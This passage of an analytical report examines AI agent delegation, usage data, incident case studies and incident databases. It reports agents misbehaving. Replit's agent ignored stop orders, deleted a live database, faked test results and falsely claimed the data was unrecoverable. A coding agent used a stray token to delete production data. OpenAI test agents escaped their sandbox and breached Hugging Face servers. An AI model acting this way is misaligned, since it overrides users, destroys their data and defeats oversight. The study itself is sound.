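| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
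| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

People seem to give agents less freedom when more could go wrong. But Anthropic selected these examples because they were extreme on one scale, and groups chosen that way will often look typical on the other. The ratings are also rough. For example, trading cryptocurrency gets a lower risk score than fixing a website, although the possible loss depends on how much money the agent controls. Some of the actions may have taken place in simulations, which Anthropic often can't distinguish from live systems.

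Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and other business functions each made up no more than a few percent. In a 2025 survey of practitioners that Anthropic cites, Pan and colleagues found that the agents companies use tend to be simple and supervised by people. So agents were still hardly used for a lot of high-stakes work.

For the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace. The average value rose by 27% between October and April. It rose by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so a shift towards more valuable kinds of work can't fully explain the increase. Success rates in coding sessions rose over the same period.

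A freelancer's price measures the benefit of getting the work done (b in the delegation model), not the loss L if it goes wrong. A script that costs $50 to write can wipe out a month of customer orders. The mix of work is a better hint about stakes. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A mistake on a running system can usually do more damage than one in undeployed code, although operating software also includes low-stakes work such as setting up a personal website.

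### What people do when accuracy is fixed

In usage records, the effect of a falling failure rate on delegation is mixed with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Experiments can isolate that effect, although their tasks are much smaller.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the system's answers to give it a fixed accuracy on each kind of task. Each participant decided 30 times whether to accept the system's answer or act independently. People delegated more when they believed the system was more accurate, so reliability affects delegation only through people's perception of it.

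Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but at only about half the rate required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Suppose a user initially believes the success rate is 80%, and this belief carries as much weight as having seen eight successes and two failures. After 20 more successes and no failures, the user's estimate should rise to 28 out of 30, or 93%. Someone who moves half as far ends up at about 87%. In the delegation model with a benefit of 1, the initial belief justifies stakes of up to 5, the fully updated belief up to 15, and the half-updated belief only up to 7.5. Slow updating therefore makes exposure grow more slowly than a safer system would justify. It would also make people slow to cut back if the system got worse.

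People also carried their beliefs about the system's accuracy from one task to the next. When they finished one task believing the system was ten percentage points more accurate, they started the next believing it was three or four points more accurate, even though its accuracy there could be quite different. People might similarly give an agent a little unearned trust with a payment system because it has been good at tidying folders.

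Biswas and colleagues studied decisions to accept a visible answer, which is a much smaller step than letting an agent act. Each task also had only one level of accuracy, so their results don't show how much more people would delegate if the failure rate on the same task were halved.

### Holding back when a mistake would be serious

It is sensible to refuse to delegate some high-stakes tasks to an imperfect system, but people also refuse when the system is plainly the better choice. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked participants to play a businessperson choosing between an algorithm and human experts. Each participant saw one of six services, three with potentially grave consequences (driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three without (matchmaking, choosing recipes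 and forecasting the weather). Participants knew that for every service the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%.

Participants received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the algorithm paid €4.80 on average and choosing the experts paid €4.40. Participants chose the experts more often as the consequences became more serious.

Under the delegation model, people should do the opposite when a system fails less often than a person, because refusing to delegate then does the most harm where mistakes are worst. With these success rates, sending 1,000 MRI scans to the experts would mean 100 more failures than sending them to the system. However, participants had the same amount of their own money at stake in all six stories. The experiment shows how people react to a description of grave harm to customers, and they might weigh the odds more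 carefully if they had to bear that harm themselves.

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes also made people less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster in experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, described in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. In one of the experiments, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

This could make delegation grow faster once failures become rare. A user who gives 50 tasks to a system that fails at 10% of them is almost certain to see a failure. If the system fails at 1%, about 60% of users will see no failures in 50 tasks, and they will have no experience that discourages them from delegating more. Caution learned from seeing errors is therefore likely to fade just as people begin to consider the system for more dangerous work. None of these experiments tests this prediction directly.

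People's worries about delegating a task depend on more than its stakes. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students trusted it least after it drafted and sent an email to a professor, rating their trust at 3.1 out of 5 and their wish to approve its actions first at 4.65. They did not respond the same way when it checked which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers considered the stakes of that task higher. The researchers suggest that people object most to actions that are both irreversible and visible to others.

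The agent also had less authority in the assignment task, since it only identified the file to submit. Five tasks and 20 students are too few to separate the effect of authority from that of irreversibility. The researchers told the students to use the agent every time, so the ratings show how the students felt, not what they would have delegated. Much of the research on delegation to AI has this limitation. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reports that in earlier work, which relied on self-reports, trust was the factor most closely linked to willingness to delegate. Participants in that work strongly preferred to keep AI in a supporting role.

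Even Anthropic, which builds Claude, says the model is not fully autonomous in any part of the company's AI research and development that it measured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of such work AI performs. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's AI research and development. It does at least large parts of the work in more than 90%. The index tracks how much work Claude does and how independently, but not how serious a mistake would be.

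### Whether people are too cautious

Anthropic concludes that models can handle considerably more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI make similar claims. All three companies sell AI systems and gain when customers use them more.

Part of Anthropic's evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Users who need a higher success rate also have good reason to delegate much shorter tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that users are too cautious.

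Gans gives a better reason to think people can lose out by being cautious. In his model, using an AI tool on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error and q is smaller when errors do more harm. Not using it is worth zero. If λ is the density of points the tool knows, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ, and the average squared error is a sixth of that. Someone who can't see the gaps should therefore use the tool only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Doubling λ lets them accept errors that are twice as harmful, the same proportional response as in the delegation model.

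Gans's bridge shows what such a user gives up. A 6-meter gap limit corresponds to a q of 1. Crossing a 2-meter gap is then worth about 0.67 on average, and crossing an 8-meter gap about −0.33. The average weighted by length is −0.13, so a user who can't tell the gaps apart is right to refuse. A user who can tell them apart gains an average of 0.13 per task, counting refused tasks as zero.

Fear of a rare catastrophic failure can keep people from using a tool even where it would be safe. Their refusal is excessive only compared with what they could do if they knew more, and people who never use the tool have little chance to learn where it is safe. With better information, they would delegate more tasks without adding much harm, because the tool would rarely fail at the added tasks.

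### How strongly delegation responds

People delegate more to AI as it becomes more reliable, but apparently more slowly than a well-informed user would, and they often resist most when the stakes are highest. This makes it less likely that every improvement automatically raises the stakes by a large amount. Familiarity, annoying prompts and new default settings also lead people to grant more authority, so delegation can rise even when the failure rate has barely changed. None of these studies measures how much exposure grows when the failure rate halves, or shows exposure growing faster than failures decline.

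If a failed Claude Code session loses exactly the value of its work, the 27% rise in value would make the average failure 27% more severe. The failure rate per session would then have to fall by 21% to keep the average loss per session the same. If the number of sessions also doubled, the failure rate would have to fall by 61% to keep total losses the same.

Doubling is a realistic assumption because the number of users doubled early in 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. It doesn't report how far the failure rate per session fell, so total losses could have risen or fallen. Most of the growth in this calculation comes from new users rather than from existing ones handing over riskier work. Some of the new users previously wrote their code by hand, and the usage data don't include the mistakes they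 made then.

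## What individual incidents show about granted authority

Usage records show how much people delegate to AI agents, but little about what they lose when an agent goes wrong. Reports of individual incidents describe those losses, and some also explain how the agent got the authority it misused. If people gave an agent more authority because it rarely failed, a later disaster shows how a falling failure rate can raise the stakes. If the authority came from a default setting or a badly designed test, a less reliable agent would have had it too.

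The five incidents compared here date from March 2024 to July 2026. They involve very different amounts of authority, from a chatbot that could only answer questions to agents that broke into another company's servers.

### A chatbot that could only give advice

In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners was advising them to break the law. For example, it told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants on rental assistance. The city had set up the chatbot to answer questions, and it couldn't issue permits or change records, so a wrong answer could do harm only if someone followed it.

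The loss is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people believed the answers. In the opening example, the programmer rejected nine in ten of the assistant's wrong commands. People who ask a chatbot about the law probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because they don't already know the answer. The city could correct an answer, but that wouldn't help a tenant whom a landlord had already turned away.

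The consequences of a small error clearly depend on how much authority the system has. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen on his card for about $31. A chatbot that misunderstood him in the same way could only have given him a bad recommendation.

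But a system without authority can still do serious harm. In another of their cases, a chatbot persona told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet, and he died trying to get there.

### One database for testing and for customers

Replit lets people build apps by describing them in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

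The agent could do this because Replit used the same database for test data and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized. Any agent with permission to change his test data could also change the live data, whether or not it had proved reliable.

The agent had already given Lemkin reasons to distrust it. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, it had covered up bugs with made-up data and false test results. SaaStr reports that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Lemkin was trying to take authority away, which is close to the opposite of the delegation route, but the product gave him no way to enforce his instructions.

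The agent also told the user that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent needed no authority to make this false claim, yet if he had believed it, he could have lost the data permanently.

Heise describes the app as a demo and says Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives the same figure for the time he had spent building the app before the deletion. Since the data was recovered, the 100 hours may be a better measure of what was at stake than of the harm done.

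Replit soon began separating development and production databases, and its documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app. The change lowers the stakes of every task, even if the agent is as likely to make mistakes as before.

### A token with more power than its owner knew

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

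The agent ran into a problem with its login details. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that the agent then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. By his account, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the token had the widest access Railway offers, and says that narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Crane complains that he couldn't restrict a token to particular operations. Both could be right about this if the narrower tokens limited which projects a holder could reach but not what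 the holder could do there.

Railway's design made the mistake worse. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

Trust may have played some part. Crane stresses that he was using what he considered the best model on the market and had given it explicit safety rules. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). He might have watched a worse agent more closely or not used one. But he had knowingly risked only a test environment, and nobody had decided that the agent was reliable enough to control the live database.

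The disruption lasted about 30 hours. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He restored a three-month-old backup, and on Sunday he announced that Railway, which had kept separate disaster backups at another site, had recovered the missing data.

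According to Leib, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane. Most of the disruption therefore came from the time it took to get the right person involved. Quick access to the disaster backups might have limited the rental firms' disruption to an hour.

Some sources still reflect early accounts of the damage, although the data was recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, dates from the day after Crane announced the recovery but still lists "significant data loss." Wang and colleagues use the deleted backups to illustrate how an action can destroy what people would need to reverse it. Anyone who rated the incident's severity from either source would probably rate it too high.

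### When the user is wrong about the stakes

In the delegation model, the user knows how severe a failure would be but may misjudge how likely it is, whereas Crane misjudged the severity.

Suppose an agent fails at 1% of 10,000 tasks. In 9,900 of them, a failure costs $50. In the other 100, the agent can also reach a live database, and a failure costs $100,000. The expected loss is about $105,000, nearly all of it from the one failure expected among those 100 tasks. A user who thinks every failure costs $50 would expect to lose only $5,000. The average failure costs about $1,050, or 21 times what that user thinks.

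If the failure rate falls to 0.5% and the user changes nothing, the expected loss halves and the average severity stays the same, so neither the severity claim nor the total-harm claim holds. Hidden authority makes failures much worse than people expect at every failure rate, but it makes them worse *as the rate falls* only if improvements lead people to expose more systems.

People might give agents more authority without making any decision about a particular database. Abdelwahab writes that many people now come to Railway through an agent, although the company designed the platform for engineers. Tokens with too many permissions are an old problem, but the popularity of agents means that more software can find and use them. If agents became popular partly because they fail less often, their reliability contributed to incidents like this one by increasing the number of people who use them.

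Agents can also gain access that a company entrusted to a person. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon assigned its Kiro coding agent to fix a bug in December 2025. The agent took on an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon presumably had good reason to give the engineer this access, but that reason was unrelated to Kiro's failure rate.

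### Files and servers that belonged to other people

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Unlike the deletion of a file, which a backup can reverse, access to a private file cannot be undone. A portal's operator can close the gap that allowed the access, but the remaining harm depends on what the files contained and where the contents went.

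Such a case would support the delegation argument if a user had given the agent wider access because of its good record. If the agent reached the files while pursuing something else, the important questions are what it could open and why it didn't stop. Either way, the people whose records are at risk didn't choose to use the agent.

The break-in a month later at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much better documented. OpenAI was using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in was mainly caused by an internal research model that the company didn't intend to release.

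The agents' task was to exploit software inside an isolated test environment. They escaped the environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers to their test problems. Some found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They accessed passwords and keys for the live systems and limited internal data, and they downloaded four private collections of code. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

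According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The repairs could restore control of the servers but couldn't undo the copying. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

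### Skill, impossible tasks and trust in a barrier

No user had entrusted these agents with anything at Hugging Face, so the case is poor evidence for the delegation route and fits the capability route better. OpenAI's report describes an earlier attempt on May 8, when an agent in a training run needed files it couldn't reach for a spreadsheet task. It tried to get onto the internet through an internal service but failed, leaving behind only a stray file. By May 26, other agents had succeeded through the same service, partly by using notes that agents had left for one another.

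The overreach was similar in May and July, but the agents in July could take it much further. (The comparison isn't a clean one, because the tasks differed and the agents in July could pool what they had learned.)

OpenAI looked back at a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common as training went on, as did unauthorized communication between agents. In this case, misbehavior was becoming both more frequent and more damaging, which is a different problem from the one the severity claim describes.

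The test encouraged the misbehavior. Its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, some of which may have no known solution. During the incident, 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they thought the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

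OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them. It says the safeguards in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is weak evidence of how often the company's customers should expect something similar.

People had several chances to stop the test. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the test and advised that there was no need to halt it. After the agents caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI removed the access they had gained, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes these missed warnings.

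OpenAI could justify testing the models with fewer safeguards because it trusted the test environment to contain them. This resembles risk compensation, except that OpenAI was relying on improved isolation rather than a fall in the models' failure rate.

### Would a less reliable system have had the same authority?

The table applies this question to all five cases and compares what people could undo afterwards.

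| Incident | Where the authority came from | Would a less reliable system have had it? | Could people undo the damage? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City chatbot | It had none | Not applicable | Yes, until someone acted on an answer | Depends on who followed the advice |
| Replit | One database for testing and live data | Yes | Yes, the user restored the data | Up to about 100 hours of work |
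| PocketOS | A token with too much access | Probably, if it had the same task | Yes, but only after a delay | About 30 hours of disruption for PocketOS and its customers |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | No, nobody can make a file unread | Confidentiality of the files |
| Hugging Face | The agents took it during a test | Yes, but it might not have escaped | Partly | Private code and data copied, servers rebuilt |

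None of the five incidents clearly shows someone seeing a falling failure rate and knowingly granting the authority that led to the damage. PocketOS comes closest, because Crane's confidence in the model may explain why it was working unattended.

This is weaker evidence against the delegation argument than it may seem, because famous incidents may overrepresent authority granted by accident. A user who knowingly gives a good agent a risky job and loses money has made an ordinary business decision that went badly. That user has less reason to write an angry post than someone who discovers a hidden permission, and reporters have less reason to cover the loss.

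The incidents suggest that much of a failure's severity depends on things other than the agent's reliability. A delay on deletions would have made the PocketOS mistake easy to reverse, and separate databases would have prevented the one at Replit. Both companies made those changes afterwards. Crane told ABC News that he would still use AI every day, so people can respond to a severe failure by lowering the stakes of each task and continuing to delegate.

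### Whether autonomy changes the kind of failure

Wang and colleagues collected many more cases to study how failures differ when an agent does more on its own. They began with 3,754 records that were in two public databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, as of June 17, 2026. The Hugging Face break-in happened too late to be included. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic" and for titles containing "agent" or "bot."

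This produced 950 candidates after duplicates were removed. The researchers checked each against its sources and kept 695 incidents, dropping those that involved no real agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or had little to do with how agents and people interact.

They then derived 12 kinds of failure from the incidents, over more than 16 rounds of revision. These include going beyond what the user asked, making an error that nobody notices, and acting before anyone can step in. One incident can involve several kinds of failure. The researchers coded each incident as low autonomy if the user was involved in every contribution the agent made, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed.

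Two researchers separately coded the same 139 incidents to test the method. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure.

All 12 kinds of failure occurred among both the 453 low-autonomy incidents and the 242 high-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy more often changed how a failure appeared than what kind of failure it was.

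In two incidents, at different levels of autonomy, people couldn't repair the harm. At low autonomy, Microsoft Copilot falsely named a German journalist as the culprit in crimes he had only reported on. Microsoft removed the result, but it was back after three days. At high autonomy, Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear one project's temporary files and deleted an entire drive partition. Stopping the false output could in principle fix the Copilot error, but attempts to recover the deleted files largely failed.

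This fits the idea that authority can make a familiar mistake more damaging. But the study doesn't measure severity or report failure rates, so it can't test the claims about severity or total harm.

The conclusion about kinds of failure also depends partly on how the researchers built their categories. They derived the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents, then revised them until the high-autonomy incidents fitted too. They acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories.

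The mix of failures varied with autonomy. Agents went beyond what the user had asked in 38% of incidents at each level of autonomy, but people had no time to intervene in 22% of high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1% of low-autonomy ones. Greater autonomy may therefore make some kinds of failure a much larger share of incidents while leaving the share of others about the same.

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences because publicity affects which incidents reach the databases. High-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between older and newer products.

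### Why the worst cases can look like a trend

A different selection of incidents could easily remove the apparent steady escalation across these five, from bad advice to an attack on another company. Wang and colleagues' collection includes a bot at an Australian telecommunications firm, in a database entry dated 2018, that kept sending technicians out by mistake, allegedly at a cost of millions. If the list began with that case, the deletion of a demo database in 2025 would look less serious than the first incident.

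Dramatic cases can also get worse over time as failures accumulate, even if the typical failure doesn't. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2. The average loss is then 2, and the share of failures with losses above x is 1/x². The largest loss among 100 failures will typically be about 10, and the largest among 1,000 about 32.

Now suppose that the failure rate halves while use grows twentyfold. There are ten times as many failures, so the worst one is about three times as bad as before, but the average severity is still 2. Someone who reads only the headlines would conclude that failures are getting more severe.

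Near misses rarely make the news. The failed attempt of May 8 became known after OpenAI investigated a much larger incident. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, but he would have had much less to report if Railway had restored his data within minutes. Other companies may have had the same kind of token on disk and an agent that never found it. We don't know how many, so we can't tell how often this arrangement leads to a loss.

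Even recorded incidents are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search hadn't selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that share holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 qualifying incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the total.

A larger collection of incidents doesn't explain where an agent's authority came from. Neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve those actions, whether people could undo the result, or who bore the harm. Researchers have to piece these facts together from news reports, which often omit them.

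## What incident databases show about counts and severity

Incident databases rarely record how an agent got its authority, but they cover more than a thousand cases over many years. If the average or total harm from failures were rising, the databases might show it, even though no single case could.

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which to include. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of Stanford University's annual review of AI. That was a record at the time and 56.4% more than in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, another 55% increase. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022.

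There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 109 incidents added to the database from February to April. Many of them happened earlier, so multiplying the count by four would not give a sound estimate for the year. Atherton had been searching news from southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed, and one of them was a Croatian deepfake from 2023. Every late addition raises the total for an earlier year, so growth rates based on totals published a year apart are provisional.

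### Why the count can rise while failures become rarer

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose use doubles, the rate of incidents per use halves, and the share of incidents that reaches the database rises from 20% to 30%. The real number of incidents stays the same, but the database's count rises by 50%. That is close to the AI Incident Database's growth in each of the last two years.

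The share of incidents that gets recorded can easily change. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, describe the steps between an event and a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI played a part, record it and pass it to somebody who will report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition. Sudden, novel harm to English-speaking people is much more likely to be recorded than slow harm that is hard to trace to AI. Of 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so a few volunteers with more free time could noticeably raise the count.

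Automated collection may count the same incident more than once. The OECD's monitor, which scans news in many languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that it may count a later follow-up story as a new incident.

A survey of companies doesn't depend on news coverage, so press attention can't explain changes in its results as easily. Stanford HAI reports that in both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the organizations surveyed had AI incidents. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with only one or two fell from 42% to 29%. But a company that doubles its use of AI would expect more incidents even if the failure rate stayed the same, and it may also have started looking for them.

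Counting rules matter too, especially for the severity claim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions differ on whether to include harm that could have happened but didn't, and asks whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many. If a faulty update made an agent issue $1,000 of wrong refunds at each of 40 companies, one database might record a single $40,000 incident and another might record 40 incidents of $1,000 each. Average severity would be 40 times higher in the first database, even though total harm is the same.

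Finally, people can misuse AI more. A fraudster who uses a voice generator to imitate a victim's daughter adds an incident to the database even though the software worked exactly as the fraudster wanted. Of the 109 incidents in Atherton's list, 22 involve synthetic-media scams, the largest group, and 11 involve synthetic sexual abuse or harassment. Only seven are failures of agents or other software that carries out work, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database. (Another of the seven is a coding agent that completed a task meant to give a new contributor some practice, so even this small group ranges from disruptive to mildly annoying.)

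### How a language model rates severity

Counts give all these events equal weight, regardless of severity. The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses a language model to rate the harm in each incident, based on reports in the AI Incident Database.

The tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) makes two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For the first, the model summarizes the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the incident to a risk category. For the second, it rates the severity of each harm, using only a structured account of the harms. Mylius removed the commentary in the original reports because it had led to wrong ratings. The model also gives a short reason for every decision, so a reviewer can find out where it went wrong.

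The scale originally covered ten kinds of harm: physical injury, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, violations of rights, harm to democratic norms and loss of privacy. The tracker now lists 13. A rating of 1 means negligible harm, and ratings of 4 and above mean severe or catastrophic harm. Mylius warns that the levels aren't equivalent across categories, so a 3 for privacy isn't necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical injury.

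Some ratings also go beyond what the reports directly describe. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a June 2026 copy of the tracker's data, with 1,498 incidents and ten kinds of harm. Each incident has 30 ratings, often based on a few news articles, because each kind of harm is rated separately for direct harm, indirect harm and harm the model infers from the account.

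In Mylius's early spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, and by more in a few. According to the repository's current description, the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The article on this is listed as forthcoming, so outsiders can't yet check the claim.

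Matching human agreement may also be a fairly easy standard to meet. Mengesha and colleagues, including Mylius, tested a similar tool on the simpler task of judging whether an incident was relevant to a particular question. For self-driving car crashes, the kappa was only 0.56 among human raters and 0.69 between the tool and the humans. Only three people rated incidents for that question, so the test can't establish that the tool was better.

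Errors of this size matter most for rare categories. Suppose a database holds 900 mild incidents and 100 severe ones, and a model misclassifies one in ten of each. It will label 180 incidents severe, and half of them will be mild. If the number of mild incidents then doubles, the number labeled severe will rise by half, to 270, even though the database still holds only 100 severe incidents.

### Fewer capability failures and more severe incidents

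According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Timeline*, the share of reported incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Of the tracker's categories, this one is closest to the everyday failures that the delegation argument is about.

Capability failures can fall as a share of incidents because systems are failing less often or because other kinds of incident are growing. Suppose the share halved, from 40% of 90 recorded incidents in 2021 to 20% of 362 in 2025. The number of capability failures would have doubled, from 36 to 72. Whether the failure *rate* had risen or fallen would depend on how much AI use had grown, which the tracker doesn't measure.

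Other kinds of incident have become more common. In the tracker's data, the proportion of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and around half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. A large increase in deepfake scams would lower the share of incidents that are capability failures even if AI systems were as unreliable as before.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that the number of incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. The number of all incidents rose by 56% that year, so most of the increase would have occurred even if the mix of severities had stayed the same. If this group exactly doubled, its share of all incidents rose by a factor of 2/1.56, or about 28%. This seems to support the claim that severity is rising, but the rise in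 measured severity is much smaller than a doubling suggests.

Part of that rise probably comes from deliberate misuse. The tracker reports that, over five years, malicious actors accounted for a significantly growing share of incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories. It doesn't give that share for 2023 or 2024. Across incidents of all severities, malicious actors accounted for 35% overall and 57% of those reported for 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview*.

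Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe incidents rose from 50 in the first year to 98 in the second, and the share from malicious actors rose from 40% to 60%. Severe incidents from misuse would rise from 20 to 59, accounting for 39 of the 48 extra incidents. All other severe incidents would rise from 30 to 39, an increase of 30%, which is slower than the 56% growth in incidents overall. Severe incidents could therefore nearly double even if failures weren't getting more severe.

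The delegation argument doesn't cover this kind of misuse, because the victim of a deepfake scam hasn't handed a task to a system that rarely fails. Better tools may help criminals commit more fraud or make it more convincing, which would be a serious but separate problem.

Changes in reporting can also produce a trend in severity. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Severity* reports that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over the past seven years, with fewer negligible cases each year. AI systems may be producing worse content, or reporters may have stopped covering mild cases, which would make the average recorded case more severe. A chatbot insulting a user, for example, was news a few years ago but hardly is now. The second explanation resembles the selection route, except that the mild failures still happen.

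### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues try to get around the count problem by estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates how the events and the exposure changed, using official reports where they exist and indirect evidence where they don't. If neither is good enough, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range, and abstains only if that doesn't produce a usable estimate.

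Each question falls into one of four groups. Harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls. It is "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. The table shows the five questions analyzed.

| What they counted | Events | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad chatbot replies to people who may be suicidal, US, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million | 4 million to 12 million conversations | Mitigating |
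| Crashes of self-driving cars, US, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 reports | 57 million to 187 million miles | Mitigating |
| Data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms | Unclear | Probably rising, amount unknown | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, US | Unclear | Rising, amount uncertain | Unclassifiable |
| Losses to deepfake investment scams, US | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

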